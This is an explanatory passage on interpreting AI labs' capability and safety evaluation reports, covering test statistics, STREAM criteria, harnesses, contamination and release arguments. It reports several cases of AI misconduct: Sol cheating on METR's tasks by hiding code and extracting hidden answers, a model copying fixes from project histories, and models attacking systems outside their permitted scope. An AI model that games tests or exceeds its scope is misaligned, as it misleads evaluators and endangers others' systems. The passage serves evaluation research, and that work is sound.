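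Comparing models takes even more questions. If o3 and o1 had scored 44 and 35 percent on a 33-question test, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points, and the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size would reach two standard errors with about 230 questions, if the two results are independent. A reader therefore needs the number of questions, criterion 2(i), to make sense of almost any other number in the report. With that number and the score, anyone can calculate a rough confidence interval when the developer hasn't given one.

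An average can hide the most dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a complete and harmful answer in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one such answer. Criterion 4(i) therefore allows for the highest score as well as the mean. Results under other conditions, criterion 4(iii), help the reader see whether the developer chose the set-up that makes its model look safest.

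### Comparing the model with people

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each, but readers couldn't tell whether that was cause for concern. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, but it still gives a much clearer idea of the model's ability.

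A human baseline can make a middling score look remarkable. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's virology score as 57.4 percent, against an expert baseline of 22.1 percent.

The reader should then check the conditions the experts worked under. People who are tired, badly paid or unable to look things up will do worse than they could, which will make the model seem more dangerous than it is. In STREAM's example, 15 scientists with doctorates have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI tools. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. A developer that has already tested people can follow most of this example just by writing down what it did.

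A human baseline may be expensive or legally difficult to collect, or the model may already be so far ahead of people that the comparison adds nothing. The developer should then explain why it has no human baseline and offer something else, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is a weak substitute, because each can be slightly better than the last, so that no single comparison looks alarming even as the ability grows to a dangerous level.

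### From the scores to the verdict

The criteria in the sixth category apply once to the whole set of tests. The hardest to meet is probably 6(ii), which requires the developer to state what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. In STREAM's example, a developer lists five conditions, including above-expert scores on at least two benchmarks, and will raise the model's risk level if three of them are met. Before testing starts, it sends the list to the British and American government institutes that test AI. It can still change its mind afterwards, but it has to disclose that it did.

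The forecast in 6(iii) covers three to six months, or one to two years for a model that people can download. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so a model just below a threshold may later cross it. Dates help with 6(iv). SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. OpenAI had SecureBio's preliminary findings from 30 October, received the final report on 13 November and released the model on 17 November. It had more than two weeks to consider the preliminary findings, but only four days for the final report.

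### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports with more detail than most. Two of the three researchers first graded most of the tests separately, but only one graded the Gemini tests at this stage. All three then discussed the grades, settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote and invited the companies to object.

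| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons-knowledge test, its best results | 5 of 19 |

These counts include criteria that the developers only partly met. The totals of 20 and 23 may be swapped, because ProtocolQA required written answers in the o3 report and should have had more criteria to meet than a multiple-choice test. Either way, the best-documented tests met only about half of the criteria.

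Together, the companies did better than any of them alone. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no labelled intervals. Each company could improve its reports by copying what a competitor had already published, so secrecy can't explain those gaps.

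No report met even the minimum for the remaining seven. Reed and colleagues single out three: 1(iii), example questions; 3(iii), full details of elicitation; and 6(ii), the results that would have changed the conclusion. Developers have some reason to be careful with each. A question about a pathogen could help an attacker, and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. A company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may be unable to write its decision as a rule.

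None of these reasons justifies leaving the subject out entirely. A developer can black out part of a question, and can describe its elicitation in general terms while showing the details to an outsider. Anthropic already published a threshold for each test in its Claude 4 report. It would also have had to state how many thresholds the model could cross before the verdict changed. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list that the company may later revise.

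All three of the study's researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they applied, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, because it came out after their reports. The study covered only three reports, chosen for their detail, so it probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was at the time.

### A test from October 2026

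On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to organisations it had approved. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biological tests. OpenAI developed one of them, a test of biorisk knowledge, with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon also worked on the long-form questions in the o3 report.

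GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of the questions and Astra refused 29.2 percent. OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer from 32 attempts, which gave GPT-Rosalind-6 78.3 percent and Astra 63.3 percent. OpenAI also scored GPT-Rosalind-6 a second time, counting every refusal as correct to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. That score was 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, the level below "Critical".

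The table applies STREAM to this test. The grades are this reference's own reading of Infobae's account of the card. A press account can show that a developer disclosed something but not that the developer left something out, so the table includes only criteria with positive evidence.

| Criterion | What OpenAI disclosed | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1(ii) Scores that would show the ability | 80 percent indicates High capability | At least partly met |
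| 3(ii) Safeguards and refusals | Refusal rates, and a score adjusted for them | Some of the fuller requirement; the minimum also needs a list of active safeguards |
| 3(iii) Elicitation | 32 attempts per question | One of several details needed |
| 4(i) Summary scores | Raw and adjusted scores, with the reason for adjusting | Met |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | The same weights with more and fewer refusals | Met |
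| 6(i) Conclusion and evidence | Above the High threshold on three of four tests, so the rating stays at High | At least partly met |

Astra and the other model share their weights, so the 15-point gap between them can't come from a difference in what they learned in training. Refusals probably account for most or all of it. Astra's score of 63.3 percent would have made it look well short of the 80 percent threshold for High capability. The adjusted score probably overstates the model's capability, because it wouldn't have answered every refused question correctly, but overstating is the safer error in a test for danger.

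The reader can also estimate the number of questions in the test, because the three scores match 47, 38 and 51 correct answers out of 60, and no smaller number of questions fits all three. If there were 60, the adjusted score of 85.0 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from 76 to 94 percent, which includes the threshold. The model would have passed by three questions. The 32 attempts don't change this uncertainty, because they add no new questions. OpenAI's decision to keep the High rating is cautious in any case, but with so few questions it would have been hard to defend a conclusion that the model fell below the threshold.

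Several things have improved since spring 2025. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally and encouraged it to share them. OpenAI now gives a numerical threshold beside the score, which partly meets 6(ii), but a reader still needs to know how many of the four thresholds the model would have had to miss for a lower rating. OpenAI also lists a "multi-select" virology test in the addendum, so it has moved away from the one-answer format that showed no difference between o3 and o1.

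Descriptions of the tests are fuller too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI reports that the test uses 21 experimental results from seven academics, who did the work in 2025 or 2026. The results were unpublished, which makes contamination unlikely. For another test, on inventing methods in computational biology, OpenAI explains how scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research, as 1(i) requires. It labels both tests "exploratory", so readers know not to give them much weight. That is wise for Bio-Probe, since 21 results are even fewer than the 33 questions in the Opus 4 report.

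Longer reports haven't always solved the problem. thezvi complained that Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon often focused on the wrong details and gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. *Evaluation Cards*, a later paper, proposes a reporting standard for both ordinary benchmarks and safety tests. It applied the standard to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and also found systematic gaps.

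## Comparing scores between reports and reproducing them

Two developers can report scores on the same benchmark after running different tests. Campsie and colleagues note that even the subset of tasks and the reasoning effort may differ.

Before comparing two scores, a reader should check these conditions, in this order:

1. the version and subset of the tasks
2. the harness
3. the reasoning effort and cost
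4. the number of attempts
5. the safeguards
6. the scoring of cheating
7. contamination

A mismatch in any of them can move a score further than the real difference between the models does.

### The tasks behind the name

SWE-bench is a family of tests in which a model has to change real software so that it passes tests the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. SWE-bench Pro also has three parts, with 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones by the count of Verdent, a vendor of coding tools. A reader who sees only "SWE-bench Pro" in a table needs to find out which part the developer used.

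The choice of subset can change a score a lot. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, has a public set and a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize reserves for its own tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, but most people quote 7.8 percent.

### One model, two harnesses

An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean the model solved 60 percent of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public set.

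ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

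| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

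The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from runs that differ in effort as well as harness. Changing only the harness makes a difference of 36 points at "max" effort and 45 points at "high". Effort changes the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. It is also a poor guide to cost. The run with no reasoning was the most expensive with both harnesses, probably because the model took more steps to finish a game without reasoning.

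OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

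OpenAI recommends comparing models with these settings because they match how ChatGPT and Codex work. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the technical point. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, saying it tests every provider's model under the same minimal conditions. It now publishes and labels both results.

The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a firm that will use Astra through OpenAI's own tools. To compare models from different companies, readers can use either the Standard results or results for each model run with its own provider's harness. Even the Standard harness may not be equally fair to all models, because it discards their earlier reasoning, and models that learned to rely on that reasoning lose more.

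TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8. These scores aren't comparable because the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement, but about eight times Sol's score rather than nearly thirteen.

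Effort settings are harder to match between companies, because each company defines its own. In the benchmark table of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Gemini's results are for "Thinking (High)" and Claude's are for "Thinking (Max)". Labelling the settings is good practice, but the labels don't show how much computing either model used. Token counts or the price of the run would be a better basis for comparison.

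### Attempts and safeguards

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists a single-attempt result beside best-of-32 results from the same outside source. Even a rare success becomes likely over 32 attempts. How much this raises the score depends on how well the tester, or the model itself, can pick out the right answer.

"Best of 32" is also different from the most common answer in 32 attempts, which OpenAI used in its biorisk test of GPT-Rosalind-6. Taking the most common answer removes rare mistakes but usually also removes rare successes. A reader therefore needs to know the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

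Safeguards can also differ between the two sides of a comparison. For Astra's launch, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI writes in its launch announcement that Sol, "without production safeguards", attacked targets outside that scope in 48 percent of cases and Astra did so in none. The sentence gives the condition for Sol only. If Astra also ran without the safeguards, the gap reflects a change in the model. If Astra had them, they may have produced part of the gap. A journalist should ask OpenAI whether Astra had the safeguards before repeating the comparison.

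### Three time horizons from the same runs

Even when all these conditions match, results can differ greatly depending on how the tester scores cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

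| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which METR can't know. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable.

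METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is the best for comparing Sol with other models, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The ranking is unreliable because it partly reflects how often each model cheats.

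The rate of cheating can also vary for the same model. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. Another tester could therefore get a different time horizon with the same tasks and scoring rule by telling the model more clearly what it may not do. To judge a score like this, a reader needs the instructions on cheating, the share of runs in which testers detected it, and the result under at least two of the three treatments.

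### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The last check is for contamination, which is hard to separate from faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's audits of two versions of SWE-bench show how the two problems interact.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, mostly hidden tests that reject correct solutions or check for features the task description doesn't mention.

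The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones that were hard for a strong model. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The figure amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Small differences near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence of differences in coding ability.

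In one faulty task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't mention that name. A correct solution that uses a different name fails. A model that saw the original fix during training may reproduce the name and pass, so contamination can raise scores on faulty tasks like this one. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it.

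OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the task, its solution and 15 turns to draw out what the tested model remembered. One judge model rated each reply, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

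This is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. Readers can't correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and contamination may have helped one company's model more than another's.

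OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where contamination was rarer and less severe. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, while a separate review by engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

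Tests that are too strict can lower a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, and tests that check too little can raise it by letting incomplete solutions pass. Engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The model that scored 80.3 percent passed about 587 tasks. Even if those included every sound task, at least 56 of them were broken by the agents' count, and at least 105 by the engineers' count.

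Even a model that never saw an answer in training can look it up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' saved histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

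Those figures are second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model, although Hyrax reports that its score dropped similarly. If the figures are right, Opus 4.8 looked up answers worth about 55 points but lost only 14 when it could no longer look them up, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. Counting every lookup as a failure would have badly underestimated the model, just as METR's strictest treatment may underestimate Sol.

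A useful statement on contamination therefore covers both training and testing. For training, the developer should explain how it searched its data for the benchmark, how many tasks it found, and how the model scored without them. Some benchmarks contain a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove copies, and the developer can confirm that it filtered out documents containing the string. For testing, it should state whether the model could access the internet or the project's history. If the developer says only that it removed benchmark data, readers can't judge how well the removal worked.

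### Changing the comparison model

A developer can test every model under the same conditions and still mislead readers by choosing which results to print side by side. One reviewer accuses Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of this, claiming that it compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always wins. His clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

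One reviewer makes this charge, and it hasn't been established. Using two comparison models isn't suspicious in itself, because Argon has no obvious single predecessor. Gemini 3.1 Pro is from Google's line of larger models but dates from February, while 3.8 Flash is much newer but from a lighter line. Google may also have designed some tests after February and never run them on 3.1 Pro. The charge is right only if Argon scored worse than the model Google left out, or barely better.

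A reader can test this charge by listing every measure in the report with the model Google used for comparison. Where one of the two models is missing, the reader can check that model's own card. If the card has a higher score on the same version of the same test, the charge holds for that measure. If there is no published score, only Google can settle the matter. It has both models and could run them on every test, so readers are entitled to an explanation for each gap.

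The same check works for comparisons with rivals. A developer may copy a competitor's score from the competitor's report, in which case the score reflects that company's harness, effort setting and number of attempts. Or it may run the competitor's model itself, using a harness built for its own model. Either method can be fair, but the reader has to know which one the developer used.

### What outsiders can rerun

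An outsider can rerun a test if both the tasks and the tested version of the model are available. This is the case for the public part of SWE-bench Pro and models on general sale. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own coding software. CAIS first had to fix several problems in its testing framework. It also documented its hardware, which can affect coding scores too.

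A successful rerun shows that a developer reported its result honestly and described the set-up well enough for others to follow. It doesn't show that the benchmark is any good, because a rerun can reproduce the score even if a third of the tasks are broken.

Outsiders can use ARC-AGI-3's open testing repository and public games, but only ARC Prize can produce a semi-private score. Cost is another barrier, since one run with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. For some safety tests, the barrier is access to the model. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and access to its raw reasoning, neither of which a university lab with an ordinary account has. If a model is downloadable, the lab can at least keep the exact version and repeat the test years later.

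Developers have good reasons to keep tests private. Public tasks end up in training data, models can find the answers online, and some tasks would help an attacker. OpenAI now advocates privately written benchmarks and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. It admits this takes a lot of resources.

But mistakes are harder to find in a private test. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because another organisation had published them. If a developer writes a private test, runs it and reports the score, nobody outside can discover that its answer key is wrong. For ordinary benchmarks, ARC Prize's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. It publishes some games, holds others back, and runs the official test itself. For dangerous subjects, a developer can let an outside body inspect the private tasks.

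### What a comparable table would state

A table for comparing scores would have one row per result, since a model can have several results on the same benchmark. Astra, for example, would need at least two rows for ARC-AGI-3. Each row would include the following:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Version of the benchmark, subset and number of tasks |
| Model | Exact version, and which safeguards were active |
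| Harness | Name and version, tools, internet access, and what the model can remember between steps |
| Effort and cost | Effort setting, limit on tokens and total price |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for choosing the answer that counts |
| Cheating | Share of runs affected, and the score with those runs as failures and as successes |
| Contamination | Method of checking, tasks affected and the score without them |
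| Uncertainty | Margin of error |
| Source | Who ran the test, when, and whether others can rerun it |

The table should use the same comparison models throughout. If a developer has no result for one of them, it should leave the cell empty and explain why, rather than substitute a different model. Developers already know most of these details for their own models, because they have to choose the settings before running a test. If they don't know the details behind a rival's published score, they should mark them as unknown and not rank the two models on that row.

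## Judging the report's conclusion about risk

To justify releasing a model, a developer has to explain, in steps a reader can follow, how the model's score supports a conclusion about risk. The decision to release can still be wrong even if the developer documents the score well enough for others to reproduce it.

### The steps from threat to release

The argument starts with a threat, such as an amateur making a known poison. The developer sets a capability threshold for that threat, tests the model and reports whether it is above or below the threshold. If the model is above it, the developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides who may use the model.

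One bad step in a report's argument can make its conclusion about risk wrong, even if the other steps are sound. For example, a filter on customers' requests, however accurate, gives no protection against a thief who copies the model's weights.

A developer that places its model below a capability threshold has to show that the model lacks that capability. If it places the model above the threshold, it has less to prove about the model, because a mistake would only mean using unnecessary safeguards. But it then has to show that the safeguards work.

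A reader can mark each step as shown if the developer gives the definition or evidence needed to check it, asserted if the developer gives only the conclusion, and missing if the developer doesn't address it.

### The biological thresholds for Opus 5.5

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. The claim that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities needs more support because it is reassuring, while the other is a concession. The marks in the table show how far the summary's passage on these weapons supports the reassuring claim. The body of the card may demonstrate a step that the summary only asserts, so readers can also use the marks to choose which pages to read next.

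| Step | What Anthropic gives in the passage | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone makes a novel chemical or biological weapon | Shown |
| Threshold | CB-2, linked to replacing scarce human experts | Shown in outline |
| Test | An "evaluation portfolio", with no test named | Asserted |
| Result | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1; several disqualifying weaknesses remain | Asserted, with a reason |
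| Safeguard | The same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Asserted |
| Remaining risk | No estimate for these weapons | Missing from the passage |
| Release decision | Release with those safeguards | Shown |

Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because it is about as capable as Mythos 5.1, which also fell short. This reasoning is valid, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the judgment about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". The passage on Opus 5.5 does not repeat that phrase.

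The word "several" is also important because Opus 5.5 may have improved on the other weaknesses that disqualified Mythos 5.1. Those improvements might affect the conclusion if the weaknesses disqualify a model only in combination, but not if any one of them is enough. To judge this, a reader needs the full list of weaknesses and the rule for combining them.

The kind of weakness a model has also matters. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes two that Anthropic cited for that earlier model. It wasted effort checking its own work, and it misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered them. These weaknesses would hold back a model working alone, but the threat involves a person, and a competent person working with the model might notice and correct both. Testing the model with a skilled user would show how much of the weakness remains.

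thezvi accepts the comparison between Opus 5 and the Mythos models on one condition, that Anthropic has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. The condition applies to Opus 5.5 too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), it costs 20 percent less per token than Opus 5 and produces output more than 30 percent faster. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make more attempts, which matters if the model succeeds only occasionally.

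A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. One critic had already objected to a rewording of CB-2 in the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic called it a clarification, but the critic thought it made the threshold harder to meet, so that a model could meet the old wording but not the new one. Before concluding that successive models have all stayed below CB-2, a reader should check that the definition was the same each time.

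The verdict depends on Mythos 5.1, so that model's card is the best place to look for evidence. Pages 17 to 32 cover chemical and biological tests and separate the automated tests for CB-1 from those for CB-2. One CB-2 test involves designing RNA sequences, and another involves predicting whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell will still package genetic material. These tasks are closer to original research than a quiz on known pathogens would be, so they suit the threat better. Outside testing doesn't supply further evidence about this threat, because METR examined Opus 5.5's effect on AI research and did not set out to check any of Anthropic's thresholds.

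The phrase "the same safeguards" in the September cards doesn't by itself show whether they mean the filter Fable 5 launched with or the later, looser one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have removed only needless refusals, without making the model more dangerous. To find out, a reader needs to know what share of dangerous requests the current filter stops and what share of harmless ones it lets through.

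### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that Astra had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI names two threats: criminals could use the model, or the model could attack systems without being asked.

OpenAI also quotes the threshold in full. A model meets it if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Both the threat and the threshold count as shown.

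The tests are fairly well described too. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model writes attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version as well, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

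A browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI therefore only partly justifies the step from the result to the threshold. This matters little, because it chose the more cautious conclusion.

A more important gap is that OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of attacks that get past all of Astra's safeguards, or the highest share OpenAI would accept. OpenAI believes that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". As support, it reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Filters and monitoring then have to catch the other 8.5 percent. The post leaves further details to the system card.

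For the second threat, OpenAI gives results from a test much like the one in its launch announcement. The models were given very hard hacking tasks but could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Here OpenAI does make clear that both ran without cyber safeguards, so the difference comes from the models, not the filters. This is better evidence than a statement that Astra is well aligned, but a reader still needs the number of tests. When an event never occurs in *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean tests, that is 3 percent, which would be serious for a model that performs thousands of tasks a day.

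OpenAI's decision to release the advanced cybersecurity features to testers first is clear and follows from the safeguards. In the post, OpenAI calls the remaining risk low enough without estimating it.

### Why Stein-Perlman found the conclusions unsupported

The best-known criticism of this kind of argument is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which examined the biological and cybersecurity tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found that the companies published strong scores and then declared the models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

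OpenAI's report on o3 was one of Stein-Perlman's examples. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not crossed its High threshold. But OpenAI considered the first of four tests nearly saturated because o3 did so well on it, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not explain why they didn't.

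The cybersecurity results had similar problems. A version of OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70 percent of a set of professional hacking exercises without internet access, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to support its conclusion, though the company gave no threshold either.

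He also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were:

- On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 percent.
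- Google DeepMind recalculated a score of about 0.15 to allow for several attempts, and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic count. They prove that large errors happen, not how often.

One reader of his post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests of the time didn't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of limited use in a real project. This is a reasonable argument for requiring more than a good test score before declaring a model dangerous. But the companies should have made it in their reports, and the same reader admitted that it didn't explain why Anthropic suspected one of its 2025 models and cleared the other.

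### What the criticism still applies to

Developers now concede more often that a model may have reached or be approaching a threshold. Anthropic began doing so in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons and released it with stricter safeguards. OpenAI later said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. After that, OpenAI made its concession about Astra, and Google admitted it could not rule out that Argon was approaching a critical level.

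The criticism is now much weaker for these thresholds, because a developer that treats a model as dangerous doesn't have to prove that it is harmless. But if a company plans for every model to be at the High level, buyers can no longer use the label to tell which model is more dangerous, so the scores become more important.

In a 2025 reply to a reader, Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. Events have partly contradicted him. After OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra might be Critical, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

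His main complaint still applies to the next threshold up. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. He noted that this didn't show Sonnet 4 was safe, because Opus 4 itself might have been dangerous. The comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is sounder, because Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. But Anthropic still doesn't state in the summary which result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. STREAM covers this point in its criterion on falsification.

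The complaint also applies to safeguards, which Stein-Perlman's post barely discusses. When a company concedes that a model could help make a weapon, the case for releasing it depends on filters, account checks and monitoring. If a report gives a refusal rate without saying what rate would be acceptable, readers can't tell whether the result is good enough, just as they can't with a biology score that has no threshold.

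### Bad results under good headlines

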